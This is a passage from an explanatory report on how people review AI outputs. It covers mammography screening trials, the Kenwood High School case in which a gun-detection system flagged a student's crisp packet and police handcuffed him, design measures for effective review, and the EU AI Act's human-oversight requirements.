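Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice also matters. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check because that takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the difference between screening and Goh and colleagues' written cases.

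In PRAIM, the radiologists also committed to a reading before they saw an alert. They then rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they were not just deferring to the software. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were mistakes. The "normal" tag, however, was visible from the start. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. If the software wrongly tags a cancer as normal, a hurried reading is less likely to catch it.

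An independent first judgement can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists in MASAI had the AI's risk scores and marks. Breast screening also has safeguards that most workplaces lack. In Germany, if either radiologist is suspicious, a group that includes a senior radiologist discusses the case before anyone calls the woman back, and a biopsy later shows who was right.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

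Reviewers can reach the right decision and still fail to prevent harm, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert's software to look for guns in video from thousands of security cameras. Omnilert's staff review the alerts first and forward the ones they consider credible. School safety staff then confirm or cancel each forwarded alert, and call the police only if they confirm it.

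On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos while waiting for a ride after football practice. The software reported a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers agreed. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", and blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

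| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

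Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers looking at the picture from the alert afterwards and concluding that it looked more like a bag. Three other people had judged the picture correctly 17 minutes before the police arrived.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that the software had raised the alert because of the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and not simply because of a crisp packet.

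According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than 4 would need police. Some of the others showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were plain errors.

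The inspector general found that enlarging the picture on a phone could hide the message saying that staff had cancelled the alert. According to the principal's account, quoted in the Banner, the principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video to enlarge the image, and tried to contact safety staff. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

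The procedures were weak too. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the finding that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training staff and police twice a year.

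The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software responds to moving objects and does not consider race. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, still believes race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software can make more errors for one racial group without receiving any information about race, as the British police face search did. A proper test would compare the rate of false alerts between racial groups of students.

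Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that "the process functioned as intended". The district's superintendent also said that the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. They are right about the cancellation, which took two minutes, but they leave out that Omnilert's own reviewers had confirmed the false detection and that the alert's format made the correction easy to miss.

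The district's account of the principal's role changed. A spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that principals are expected to work with the central safety office. The district later said that principals receive alerts only for their awareness. The police maintained that the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators.

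On November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. None of their allegations has been tested in court. According to *Omnilert*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. In the complaint, as reported in Simpson's (2026) *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers came and handcuffed all four students. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that Omnilert was negligent, and that the schools lacked adequate procedures. They want damages and a court order stopping the county from using such software until it has better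 procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations.

The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) repeats the figure. If alerts with such scores are common and fewer than 1 in 100 needs the police, anyone who reads the score as the chance of a real threat will greatly overestimate that chance. However, one wrong answer at 90% doesn't show that a score is miscalibrated.

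### Making review work

The evidence supports several design measures. One is to collect the reviewer's judgement before showing the software's. The software can display the question "What is this person holding?" and reveal its own answer afterwards. For alerts this is only partly possible, because the reviewer knows that the software has flagged something. Mixing in some unflagged images would prevent the reviewer from assuming that every image had been flagged. When two people review a case, the second should not see the first one's decision.

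Organisers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by seeding the alerts with test cases that have known answers. Airports already insert artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners watch. If a reviewer handles 1,000 alerts a year and fewer than 10 are real, ordinary work includes too few real alerts to measure how often the reviewer misses one. A reviewer who finds 45 of 50 seeded guns has a measured recall of 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Seeding makes targets less rare, which may itself reduce misses. Organisers can also test for automation bias by attaching wrong machine answers to some images and counting how often reviewers accept them. The software must stop every seeded case from reaching the police.

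Reviewers also need time. In PRAIM, the median reading time for examinations with a safety-net alert was 99 seconds, while Omnilert's spokesperson said the company had verified and forwarded the Kenwood image "within seconds". Since a real gun requires a fast response, hiring enough reviewers for busy periods is more sensible than letting each one take as long as they like. Reviewers need authority too. At Kenwood, the safety staff could cancel the alert, but a principal who had not seen the cancellation could still set off an armed response.

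A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. If each recipient had a 2% chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police, the chance of at least one call would be 6% with 3 recipients and 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵) with 15. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its head of school security told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives.

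A screenshot of an alert stays the same after staff cancel the alert, so fewer recipients and a better app would not have solved that problem. To solve it, the Lawyers' Committee recommends sending cancellations automatically to the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. Dispatchers would also tell the officers that the call came from an AI alert. At Kenwood, a dispatcher following this rule would have seen that staff had cancelled the alert more than ten minutes earlier.

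### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The Act also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the trial with 44 trained doctors suggests that awareness alone may not protect them from it. Article 26 obliges organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

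Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both confirm only 1%. As with sensors that must agree, they also miss more true matches. The benefit shrinks if the second person sees the first one's decision, or if both look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national lawmakers may waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are some of the main users of the technology.

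The Act does not apply in Maryland, and even in Europe its list of high-risk uses does not clearly cover a detector that looks for guns without identifying anyone. Article 14 does not yet apply to listed systems either. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.
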